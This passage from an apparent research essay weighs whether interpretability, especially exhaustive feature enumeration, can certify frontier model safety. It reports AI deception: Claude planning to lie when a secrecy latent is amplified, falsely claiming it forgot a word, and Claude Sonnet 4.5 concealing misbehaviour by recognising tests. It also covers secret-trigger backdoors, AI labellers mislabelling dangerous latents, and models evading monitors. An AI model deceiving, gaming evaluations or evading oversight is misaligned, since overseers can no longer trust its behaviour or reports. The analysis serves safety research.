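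This would explain why loss falls smoothly with model size even if each skill appears abruptly. It would also mean that, if every quantum takes the same space to describe, a model ten times as large needs an explanation ten times as long. The smaller model's explanation would still be useful, since the larger model would have all the same quanta plus nine times as many new ones.

In six Pythia models, loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. If a model had learned a billion quanta, the most common 100,000 would account for about 76% of the times the model uses a quantum, and the other 24% would be spread over nearly a billion rarer ones.

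Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens whose loss depended on the weights in a similar way. Many groups were coherent, and one consisted of predictions that continue a number sequence. The group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, whereas the loss curve implies −1.083, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in their measured slope at 0.2 or more. If −1.24 is right, the 100,000 most common quanta would cover about 95% of uses instead of 76%.

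The loss curve can't test the fourth step, in which each quantum has its own weights. If quanta shared weights, their number might grow as *N*^*g*, and loss would fall as *N*^−*g*α. The measured exponent of 0.083 gives only the product of *g* and α. The group sizes suggest an α of 0.24, give or take 0.2, so a model ten times as large could have from 1.5 to about 120 times as many quanta.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. The Pythia models' predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, so many quanta would have to contribute to each prediction. Michaud and colleagues also treat quanta as independent, although some skills probably build on others. A new skill that does so might add little to the total explanation size, because most of its parts would already be counted.

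*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training. The paper offers several alternatives, including one in which the exponents for model size and training are equal, but does not claim that this one fully describes scaling either.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B performs a single skill, completing arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the model work out the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

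They then looked inside those MLPs. For each of the four operators, 3,200 neurons (200 in each of 16 layers) were enough for high faithfulness. An automated method matched 91% of them to simple rules. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Many such neurons each make the right number slightly more likely, and none determines the answer alone.

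To check that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Removing the neurons for several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more. They found similar results in three other models, including one with 70 billion weights.

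The results also allow a rough estimate of how many distinct neurons the four circuits contain together. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, which gives 1,440 per operator, or 5,760 in total. Each of the rest serves two, three or four operators, which adds between 1,760 and 3,520 distinct neurons. The total is therefore about 7,500 to 9,300, compared with 12,800 if the circuits shared none. The four behaviours are closely related, and on average each operator after the first reuses between 37% and 55% of its neurons.

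If other skills work this way, an explanation of a whole model would be much longer than a list of the algorithms that people use for the same tasks. For example, column subtraction takes a few lines to describe and works for numbers of any length, while a bag of heuristics needs a line for each rule and may need more rules as the range of numbers grows. In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of heuristics built up gradually over training, with no sign that a general algorithm was replacing it.

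Many of the 3,200 neurons follow the same template with different numbers, so they don't each need an unrelated description. Later work may shorten the account further. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent numbers digit by digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark, as cited in Videla's *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, argue that models place numbers on helices and add them using trigonometry. A neuron that favours a range of answers might then be one piece of a regular structure, and describing that structure could cover many neurons at once.

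The new work on language and arithmetic gives more support to the idea that models use heuristics. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for finding which part of a sum to calculate first scored only 0.24 when tested on doing the sum. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models may use heuristics to handle several terms at once, rather than parsing the expression and then calculating step by step as a person would. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their results are for models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. Models that read one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

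### The facts themselves

Better descriptions might shorten the account of how a model does arithmetic, but they can't shorten the account of the arbitrary facts it has stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese hacking contest that began in 2014. Nobody can derive that year from other knowledge, so a model that reliably gives that year must have stored it, and an explanation that reproduces the model's answers must contain it too.

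The facts a model can recall set a minimum length for a complete explanation of it. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to specify, so an explanation of a model that recalls a billion such years needs at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes, for the years alone. The model has to store these years too. Li cites estimates that transformers can store about 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per weight, so a billion years would take up roughly 2.5 to 4.5 billion weights.

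At 2 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold at most 250 gigabytes of facts. If it held that much, a complete explanation would have to be at least 250 gigabytes long, an eighth of the size of the weights at 16 bits each. A real model also uses weights for grammar and reasoning, so its minimum would be lower.

The floor rises with model size. Li asked 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, up to 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. The share of right answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights (*R*² = 0.91). In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token.

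Better training doesn't seem to reduce the size a model needs to recall facts. Newer models did no better on factual questions than older models of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. If factual recall had followed the trend for reasoning, scores would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

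A long explanation of this kind needn't be hard to understand. It could consist of a table of facts and an account of how the model looks them up. The table would grow with the model's knowledge, but each entry would be simple and software could search it. The lookup might work much the same way for every founding year, so one description could cover a billion facts. Those facts might add almost no edges between heads and MLPs to the union, but they could add a great many latents if the model has a separate rare feature for each fact.

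The two pieces may be hard to separate in practice. Researchers would have to show that the table matches what is in the weights, where superposition can mix many facts together. Facts and procedures are also less distinct than the table suggests. Nikankin and colleagues treat their arithmetic neurons as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the input retrieves a set of likely answers. If much of a model's reasoning works like that, the part that grows with the model will include many of its skills as well as its facts.

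## What measured sizes imply for enumerative safety

Enumerative safety doesn't require anyone to read a complete explanation of a frontier model, which would be far too long. The certifier only has to go through the list of features and find nothing dangerous, and software could do much of that. A larger explanation then mainly means more work. But a developer could do all of that work and still not know that the model is safe, because the approach also rests on assumptions that have little to do with size.

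### The argument in four premises

Elhage and colleagues proposed the approach because they wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Checking every feature would, in a sense, cover all of the model's behaviour, including problems nobody knew to look for. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes a complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over", but calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

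Neither text sets the argument out formally. It seems to need four premises:

1. The model's computation consists of features.
2. Researchers can find all of them.
3. Someone can check each feature and tell whether it is dangerous.
4. A model with no dangerous features does nothing dangerous.

Reconstruction error is the most relevant measurement for the first premise, and dictionary size for the second. The third requires an amount of work equal to the dictionary size multiplied by the work of checking one latent. The fourth depends on how features act together, so the relevant sizes are circuit sizes.

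### Whether a model consists only of features

A researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, calls the first premise the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes with is a direction in its activation space, and people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. The researcher accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many concepts as directions, because there is plenty of evidence for it, but worries that success with the weak version has led people to assume the strong one.

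Some variables in a program, such as a loop counter that tracks how many times a step has run, correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a feature like this, someone looking at the texts that activate it might see no pattern.

Other knowledge may have no variable of its own. A chess program could move its knights correctly without representing the rule anywhere, if many smaller mechanisms together produced only legal moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though nothing inside a bacterium represents that goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, a search for a feature representing the goal would not find one.

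Arithmetic in Llama3-8B is a mild case of tacit knowledge, since many neurons each make the right answer slightly more likely and none computes it alone. Researchers could still match most of those neurons to simple rules, which suggests that tacit knowledge needn't be invisible. But a certifier who read the rules one at a time might not realise that together they perform subtraction.

Reconstruction error doesn't settle whether the strong hypothesis is true. If it were, the error should approach zero as dictionaries grow, provided enough latents can be active at once. The fit for GPT-4 leveled off above zero instead, but this could have several causes besides computation that isn't made of features.

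Defenders can protect the premise by broadening the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues wanted the definition to include features that people don't understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovers before any scientist does. A loop counter would also qualify. But this makes the third premise harder to defend, because nobody can say whether a feature is dangerous without knowing what it is for.

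### Whether researchers can find them all

Elhage and colleagues treat listing the features and undoing superposition as the same problem. Someone who knew every feature's direction could translate the model's activations into those of a larger, imaginary model with one neuron per feature, and go through those neurons one by one. Nobody knows how large the imaginary model is, but Elhage and colleagues guessed that for a very large language model it might have a thousand or more times as many neurons as the real one.

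Two years later, Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features either, and said they wouldn't know how to tell when they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short even in the one layer they studied. Finding all the features in all the layers with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

A certifier may not need every feature, though. A feature for one coffee shop in San Francisco is unlikely to matter, and a dictionary could cover the dangerous concepts long before it was complete. Dictionaries pick up common concepts first, and people often write about lying and weapons. The smallest Claude dictionary already had a latent for secrecy, and the largest had latents for treacherous turns, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and biological weapons.

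This works for dangers that are common in ordinary text, but not for a model that has learned to misbehave only in response to a secret trigger, which might never appear in the text used to train the dictionary. That text can also lack relevant formats. The Claude dictionaries' training data included no conversations in the format that the finished Claude model uses.

Templeton and colleagues saw some signs that latents work outside their training data. They trained the dictionaries on text alone, but many latents also responded to images of the same concepts. A latent for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to code that contained them. If this holds generally, a dictionary trained on text about a danger might also detect the danger itself. The researchers call these observations very preliminary.

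### What checking the list would cost

The largest Claude dictionary had about 12 million live latents, too many for Templeton and colleagues to inspect exhaustively. They searched for interesting ones instead, mostly by prompting the model about a subject and looking at which latents were most active. That is a good way to find a latent for deception, but it can't rule out others.

Claude 3 Opus, a language model, was also used to test some of the descriptions. It read roughly 1,000 passages on which a latent was active and rated how well the description fit each one, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fits the highlighted text cleanly). This allows a rough estimate of the resources a full check would need.

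Suppose a person needs 10 minutes per latent and works 2,000 hours a year. Suppose also that an AI labeller uses 2,500 tokens per latent to read examples and write a description, and 100,000 tokens to test that description on 1,000 short passages, at $1 per million tokens. All these figures except the 1,000 passages are assumptions, and the totals change in proportion to them.

| Latents | People, 10 minutes each | AI, description only | AI, with 1,000 test passages |
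|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1,000 person-years | $30,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1 billion | 83,000 person-years | $2.5 million | $100 million |
| 24 trillion | 2 billion person-years | $60 billion | $2.4 trillion |

The second row is roughly the size one would estimate from rare concepts such as coffee shops, and roughly what a 100-layer model would need if each layer had its own dictionary of 12 million. The third row uses the extrapolation from the GPT-4 scaling law as an extreme case.

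Checking the first row by hand would take about a thousand people a year, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. AI labellers could do it for much less than the cost of training a frontier model, and a large developer could still afford them at a billion latents. Automation therefore solves the problem of volume unless the true number of latents is closer to the bottom row. Long before the number got that high, finding the latents would probably cost more than labelling them.

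Automation can't find features that are missing from the dictionary, since a labeller can describe only the latents it is given. It also can't make an unclear latent clear. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that some SAE latents don't correspond to anything interpretable. A labeller will usually write labels for those too.

Even a good description can be incomplete in a way that matters for safety. The ratings from Claude 3 Opus measure whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. A latent called "biological weapons" might respond only to news reports about them and stay inactive when the model gives instructions for making them. Weak activations also matched the descriptions less well than strong ones.

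It is also unclear whether to trust the AI labeller. Olah compares AI-written explanations to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can follow in full. The explanations are harder to verify, because a program can check a proof step by step and no such procedure exists for a description of a latent. If one AI system audits another, the audit may also fail in the same circumstances as the developer's other safety measures, because those increasingly rely on AI too. Olah would accept AI speeding up the research if people verify the important parts.

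Spot checks by people give limited assurance. Suppose reviewers draw 3,000 of the 12 million labels at random, spend 500 hours checking them and find no mistakes. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, but that still allows for up to about 12,000 wrong labels. If the labeller had deliberately mislabelled only the 50 most dangerous latents, the reviewers would have had about a 1% chance of drawing any of them.

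It would help to use several unrelated labellers and to test each label by changing the latent's activity and seeing what the model does. Both multiply the cost, but it would still be manageable for 12 million latents. People would remain the bottleneck wherever the judgment is hard to automate. *Returning to ARC* describes a future in which AI speeds up most work but may still produce conceptual research that is "slop" optimised for short-term performance, so human work becomes scarcer relative to what needs doing.

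### Whether a clean list would mean a safe model

A complete list of any frontier model's latents would probably include some that look dangerous. Templeton and colleagues weren't surprised to find latents for deception and power-seeking, because varied training text contains countless stories about betrayal and killer robots. They caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model also needs some concept of deception to recognise a scam or explain the plot of *Othello*.

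A further experiment forced some latents to be far more active than normal. With the secrecy latent at five times its usual maximum, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. So the latent affects behaviour in roughly the way its label suggests. But the experiment doesn't show whether the latent has this effect at normal strength, or how often Claude lies without this interference.

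The certifier therefore has to ask how the model uses each feature, which a list of features doesn't show. This is a problem even when the features look harmless. Claude 3 Sonnet completes the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento", and the five features that mattered most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. A reader who saw those five in a list couldn't tell that the model can chain them into an answer, and a model might combine its knowledge of chemistry, shipping and persuasion just as easily.

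In another of their examples, which involves dishonesty, they told Claude to forget a word. Claude cannot do this, but it claimed that it had. They found that a latent for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the false answer. When they raised the latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Few certifiers would mark a latent for inner conflict as dangerous or as a safeguard.

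Checking combinations as well as single latents isn't feasible by brute force. Twelve million latents form 72 trillion pairs, which would cost about $180 billion to label at the price assumed above. The Kobe Bryant example involves five latents at once, and there are about 2 × 10^33 possible sets of five.

Most of those sets will never matter, because the weights determine which features can affect which others. From the start, Elhage and colleagues treated listing the features as a step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit don't exist, not as a certification in itself. This is the best reply to the objection, but it makes the project much larger, because the certifier must also know the connections between features and rule out every route to a dangerous behaviour.

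### Explanations too long to use

The general case against full reverse-engineering is that measured circuits and dictionaries tend to grow with the model, and some reconstruction error has remained at every size tried so far. If these trends continue, each new frontier model will be harder to explain than the last.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the goal itself is mistaken. They were responding in part to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. In their view, AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak connections, and scientists don't explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without following every molecule.

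The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, but people would like an explanation short enough to hold in mind. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, the model could presumably have been far smaller.

This counts heavily against a short explanation, but enumerative safety calls for a long list with short entries. Olah had already suggested that such a list could be manageable because features seem to come in families. For example, some language models appear to have neurons for a particular word in a particular language. With 100,000 words and 100 languages, this family could have 10 million members, but the phrase "word X in language Y" would describe them all. A database with millions of entries is easy to use if it has a clear structure, and Olah hopes networks will be similar.

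Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any compression loses edge cases, which are often where the risks are. In the example, a one-sentence description of 10 million features is no use if the dangerous feature is the exception. Software could catch some exceptions by testing every feature in a family against the family's rule, but this would save only reading time, because every feature would still need checking.

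Their practical evidence is less favourable to the field. The Chinchilla study took months of intensive work on one task, and the parts it identified did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. They conclude that researchers should work from the top down, and they favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change the model's behaviour. They say it has already made models more honest and harder to attack.

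The weather comparison is weaker than it looks, because a forecast that is wrong one day in ten can still be useful, while a single exception disproves the claim that a model will never do something. Olah also warns that working from the top down makes it easy to find what one is looking for. For example, a simple classifier can find a "dog head detector" in a layer of an image model that has only detectors for snouts and fur, because those together predict a dog's head very well. Neither point reduces the work that the bottom-up approach requires.

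### Learning from small models

Optimists can also cite measurements showing that circuits take up a smaller share of the model as models grow, that small and large Pythia models use similar procedures, and that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits.

The falling share is the weakest of these, because the amount of checking depends on the number of parts. Recurring procedures are more useful. If a larger model does a task in a way researchers already know, they only have to confirm the match and look for differences. Olah imagined a periodic table of features that recur from model to model, so that work on one model would carry over to the next.

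*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao, relies on this kind of learning. Gao compares the IOI circuit, which has over two dozen heads with 64 channels each, to circuits in weight-sparse models that perform a task of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. With better measures of interpretability, Gao thinks researchers could work up to an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which would teach them a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. They might also find recurring motifs and use them to make the methods more efficient.

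The saving in human work could be large. If a model had 100,000 behaviours and each took a person three months, the total would be 25,000 person-years. The simple circuits in weight-sparse models took about a day each, which would reduce the total to 400 person-years. This assumes that the other behaviours are as simple as the ones the researchers chose. Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

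Gao also accepts that circuit sparsity can't itself scale to frontier models, but argues that it lets researchers study small models with few preconceptions and that what they learn will lead to methods that do scale. Measured sizes can't confirm or refute this, since it is a prediction about research. The prediction would be much more credible if an interpretable GPT-1 existed and had made the next model easier to explain.

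Gao thinks full understanding is worth pursuing because methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao compares pursuing full understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program. Each print statement gives a few bits of information, but a debugger can show at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

The commenter who objected that no human can contain all the detail of an AI model also considered whether people might settle for good heuristic arguments, rather than proof, that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but thinks that backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. The commenter also questions whether such a reduced goal should still be called ambitious.

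### Pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up full reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. One reason is that dictionaries leave a large approximation error that shows no sign of going away, and another is that nobody has found a way to make interpretable models efficient enough for the frontier. Models also now do much of their work over many steps, calling tools and reading their own earlier output, and a dictionary of the activations at one layer doesn't describe that process.

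The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, and the researchers understood very little of what else the model was doing.

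For a certifier, the example shows that a tiny part of an explanation can reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss. But the correction was only partial, so 8% may not be the true rate, and the method provides no way to know what remains hidden. Enumerative safety was meant to provide that assurance, and nothing in the pragmatic approach replaces it.

The team also questions whether approximation error is worth tracking. It spent much of 2024 reducing the error of its SAEs, but couldn't learn from the lower error what the SAEs were good for. Zero error would be ideal but seems unrealistic, and nobody knows how much error is acceptable. The team now prefers to judge every method, including ambitious ones, by whether it succeeds at tasks with clear answers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a move to problems that researchers can test on today's models.

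Time is a large part of Nanda's case. Introducing an interview, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level. So even if Gao's plan to work up from GPT-1 is sound, it may finish too late. In its own statement, the team is less pessimistic and writes that ambitious work could pay off with more time and investment.

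A second commenter on Gao's post argues against dropping the ambitious work entirely. If developers use an interpretability tool to find bad behaviour and then train it away, they also reward models that hide the behaviour from the tool. The commenter thinks this limits any pragmatic method, and that deeper understanding may be harder to fool. It would at least help developers fix the cause of a problem instead of training against the tool's signal.

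*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both Nanda and Gao, and argues that each gets something important right and misses something too.

### Goals that need less than the whole list

An auditor looking for evidence of danger doesn't need a complete dictionary, because one well-tested example of a model hiding its intentions is enough to stop a release. Researchers have practised this kind of audit by giving a model a hidden goal and asking colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. SAEs have helped with that task, and the Google DeepMind team still considers them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. None of this depends on the strong feature hypothesis being true. However, failing to find evidence of danger does little to show that a model is safe.

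*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) proposes using interpretability to evaluate models alongside benchmark scores. Two models might get the same score for different reasons, and those reasons could show which one will fail elsewhere. One proposed use is tracing unwanted behaviour to its root cause so that developers can fix it. This only requires an explanation of that behaviour, but the proposal is conditional on interpretability being trustworthy.

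A more demanding goal is to explain everything a model does within one narrow area. Gao suggests that circuit sparsity could do this for an existing dense model. Researchers would train a sparse model and use the bridges described earlier to tie its representations to the dense model's, but only on one kind of text. Another option is to make only part of a network sparse and train the network so that the behaviour of interest ends up in that part.

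A developer might try to explain one area of a model's behaviour, such as every route by which it decides whether to answer requests about biological weapons. The size of that explanation depends much more on how broad the area is than on the size of the whole model. If the area contained 100 behaviours and each took a day to explain, one person could explain them all in five months.

The hard part of explaining a model separately on different kinds of input is the boundaries between them. Elhage and colleagues considered explaining models on narrow kinds of input, where the active features interfere less, and decided this wouldn't be enough. Claims about safety have to hold for all inputs, including unusual ones, and an attacker will look for a request about weapons that doesn't resemble one. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asks whether researchers could cover all the relevant data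 with small regions, each with its own explanation, and still have no explanation of the whole. If so, the developer would also need a reliable way to tell which region an input belongs to, and the model's behaviour at the edges of the regions would remain unexplained.

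## Why the data fit opposite forecasts, and which measurements would decide

How much work any of these plans would take on a frontier model depends on how much explanations grow between the models researchers have measured and the ones they worry about. People can cite the same measurements for opposite forecasts. Some expect slow growth, because larger models mostly repeat procedures researchers already know. Others expect explanations to grow about as fast as the models, which would make full reverse-engineering harder with each release.

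The disagreement is largely about the value of one exponent, *g*. If explanation size is proportional to *N*^*g*, where *N* is the number of weights in the model, *g* is near 0 for slow growth and near 1 for fast growth.

### What five or six models can show

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* gives correlations between model size and circuit size but no margins of error. The usual method for finding a rough 95% interval is to convert each correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert both ends back to correlations. Assuming that each correlation comes from six Pythia models, the standard error of *z* is about 1/√(6 − 3) = 0.58.

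| Task | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.9 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| IOI, subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Pronouns | 0.6 | −0.41 to 0.95 |

Only the greater-than interval excludes zero. All four correlations are positive, which helps a little, but they come from the same six models, so they aren't four independent results. Pythia-2.8B, the largest model, accounts for 63% of the variance in size among the six, so an unusual circuit in that model could change every correlation substantially.

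A correlation doesn't give *g* anyway. The edge counts that Bayat Makou and colleagues published for five Pythia models do allow an estimate, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of circuit size and number of weights. (The exponents given earlier for these circuits relate their size to the model's edges. People usually describe frontier models by their weights, so this fit uses weights.)

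| Circuit | Best estimate of *g* | 95% interval | Growth if the model grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, threshold chosen for each model | 0.38 | −0.64 to 1.39 | 14 times (0.01 to 15,000) |
| Copying, one common threshold | 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.79 | 9 times (0.4 to 240) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.68 | 0.17 to 1.19 | 110 times (3 to 3,700) |

The copying circuit at a common threshold rules out a *g* of 1, and the agreement circuit rules out a *g* of 0. A forecaster could therefore support either side by choosing the task. These intervals are also too narrow because they assume that a power law fitted over a twentyfold range of model sizes still holds for models a thousand times larger.

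### A thousandfold gap

The largest model in the four-task comparison has 2.8 billion weights, and a frontier model might have a few trillion, about a thousand times as many. For a thousandfold increase in weights, a *g* of 0 means no growth, 0.5 means 32-fold growth and 1 means 1,000-fold growth. Pythia-1.4B's copying circuit has 2,277 edges, so in a model a thousand times as large, it would have 2,277, 72,000 or 2.3 million edges, respectively.

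Even the thousandfold figure is a guess, because developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used how fast and how cheaply companies served their models to estimate about 200 billion weights for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. Erdil thought the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Another method, used in Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, infers size from how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly. Its estimates for GPT-5.5 range from about 2 trillion to 10 trillion weights, depending on the scoring rule.

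If *g* is 1, the circuit becomes 71 times as large when the model grows from 2.8 billion weights to 200 billion, and about 3,600 times as large when it grows to 10 trillion. If *g* is 0.5, the circuit becomes about 8 and 60 times as large.

According to Erdil's history, newer models were better than GPT-4 but apparently much smaller. Developers had trained them on more text for their size and had probably taught them to imitate larger models. Erdil expected sizes to rise again in the next generation. If explanation size depends mainly on what a model can do, the number of weights is the wrong thing to extrapolate from. The Pythia trend can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of size, because every model in the family was trained on the same amount of text.

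### Which tasks and models got measured

The growth curves come from tasks that small models can do, and most were measured in the Pythia family, so they describe how Pythia models distribute the computation for an easy task across their components.

Results from other model families vary a lot, even at similar sizes. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "engineer" is a likely noun after "The bridge was inspected by the", and "storm" is likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". They looked for the smallest circuit with 85% faithfulness in each of four models. The circuit used 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B, and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

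Part of this difference may come from reporting shares of edges instead of counts. In the graphs Senthil Kumar used, Qwen3-4B has about four times as many edges as Gemma-3-4B, so a quarter of the share would be about the same number of edges. Other parts of the result are harder to dismiss. When Punzo and colleagues tried the circuits on sentences from another dataset, Qwen's got 33% right and Llama's got 91%, and a smaller circuit that works on fewer sentences isn't a shorter explanation of the same behaviour.

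Punzo and colleagues also selected examples within each task. They kept only the sentence pairs that a model got right, between 45% and 50% of the total, and searched for the circuit on the pairs where the model was most confident. This is standard practice and makes the circuit easier to find, but the counts then cover a different set of sentences for each model and leave out whatever makes the model fail.

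### How frontier systems differ from the measured models

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. It has 43 times as many total weights as Pythia-2.8B but only 1.8 times as many active weights. With a *g* of 1, a forecaster would predict that circuits grow 43-fold or 1.8-fold depending on which weights they counted, and nobody has established which count is right for circuits.

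A mixture-of-experts design might make models easier to explain. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compared toy versions with dense models that had as many active or total weights, and found less superposition in the mixtures. Individual experts also represented features more cleanly. But an explanation must also cover the router, and similar prompts may go to different experts. Xu's count of four induction heads in OLMoE doesn't test whether the design makes models easier to explain, because OLMoE's experts are MLPs and Xu counted attention heads. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights.

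The Pythia models only learned to predict text, whereas developers also train frontier models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. Reinforcement learning might mostly change when a model uses the procedures it already has, in which case the explanation would hardly grow. It might also create new procedures, which the explanation would have to include. None of the growth curves covers this stage of training, but researchers could count the same circuits before and after it in an open model.

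Frontier models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but the circuits described so far explain the choice of a single token. Suppose a replacement model picks the same token as the original 99% of the time, which is far better than any full replacement has done. If the errors were independent, its chance of reproducing 1,000 tokens exactly would be about 1 in 23,000. It might still reach the same conclusion in different words, but token-by-token scores wouldn't show whether it had.

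A model's written reasoning could make reverse-engineering easier if it showed how the model reached its answer, but whether it does seems to depend on more than size. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored how faithfully the written reasoning of 12 models reflects what led to their answers, and found almost no relationship with the number of active weights (*R*² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion weights each scored 56% and 81%. If internal explanations vary this much between models of equal size, a curve based on size alone would predict them badly.

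### Predicting the largest model before measuring it

The most direct test of *g* is to make a forecast and check it. Researchers would study several fixed tasks in at least three model families, with several sizes in each, using the same unit, ablation rule and search method throughout. For each model they would publish the full curve of faithfulness against circuit size, as Elimadi did for two versions of GPT-2 small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. They would hold back the largest model in each family and publish a prediction for it before measuring it.

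If the largest model is ten times the size of the next one, its circuit should be about the same size as the smaller model's at every faithfulness target if growth is slow, and about ten times as large if growth is fast. With an exponent *g* of 0.5, it should be 3.2 times as large. If the two models' curves of circuit size against faithfulness crossed, no single *g* would describe the task.

Eight models spaced evenly from 100 million to 70 billion weights would be enough to distinguish *g* values of 0, 0.5 and 1 over that range, if the counts scatter around the trend as much as the copying circuits did at the common threshold. They would estimate *g* to within about ±0.15, compared with ±0.46 for the five Pythia models. Mixing model families would add scatter, so the real margin would be wider.

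The main obstacle is that the measured size of a circuit depends heavily on the search method. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports a case in Llama-3-8B where EAP-IG could not reach a certain level of faithfulness even with 300,000 edges, or 18% of the model, while a better search reached it with 5,000. The search method alone therefore changed the measured size at least 60-fold, which is more than the growth that a *g* of 0.5 predicts for a thousandfold larger model. Researchers would have to run several methods on every model and report the smallest circuit that any of them finds.

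A study can also miss small circuits if the smallest size it tests is too large. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models handle gender, looked for circuits with 80% faithfulness in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. It tried 10,000 edges, then 20,000 and so on. These sizes were reasonable for the study's purpose, since 10,000 edges is less than 1% of the edges in such a model, but the results can't show whether 500 edges would have been enough.

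The test also needs a definition of "needed". Punzo and colleagues found that removing the 20 top-ranked edges destroyed the behaviour in all four of their models, from GPT-2 small to those with 4 billion weights. Counting only those edges would show no growth with model size, but the circuits that could do the task by themselves were far larger.

Researchers have run only parts of this test. Punzo and colleagues tested a range of circuit sizes in four model families but used only one model from each, so their results can't separate the effect of model size from that of family. Outside groups could run the whole test on open-weight models, but would need a developer's help to run it on closed ones. The open models that Li tested for factual knowledge include one with 1.6 trillion weights, so the held-out model could be roughly frontier size if someone paid for the computing.

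### Tasks that only large models can do

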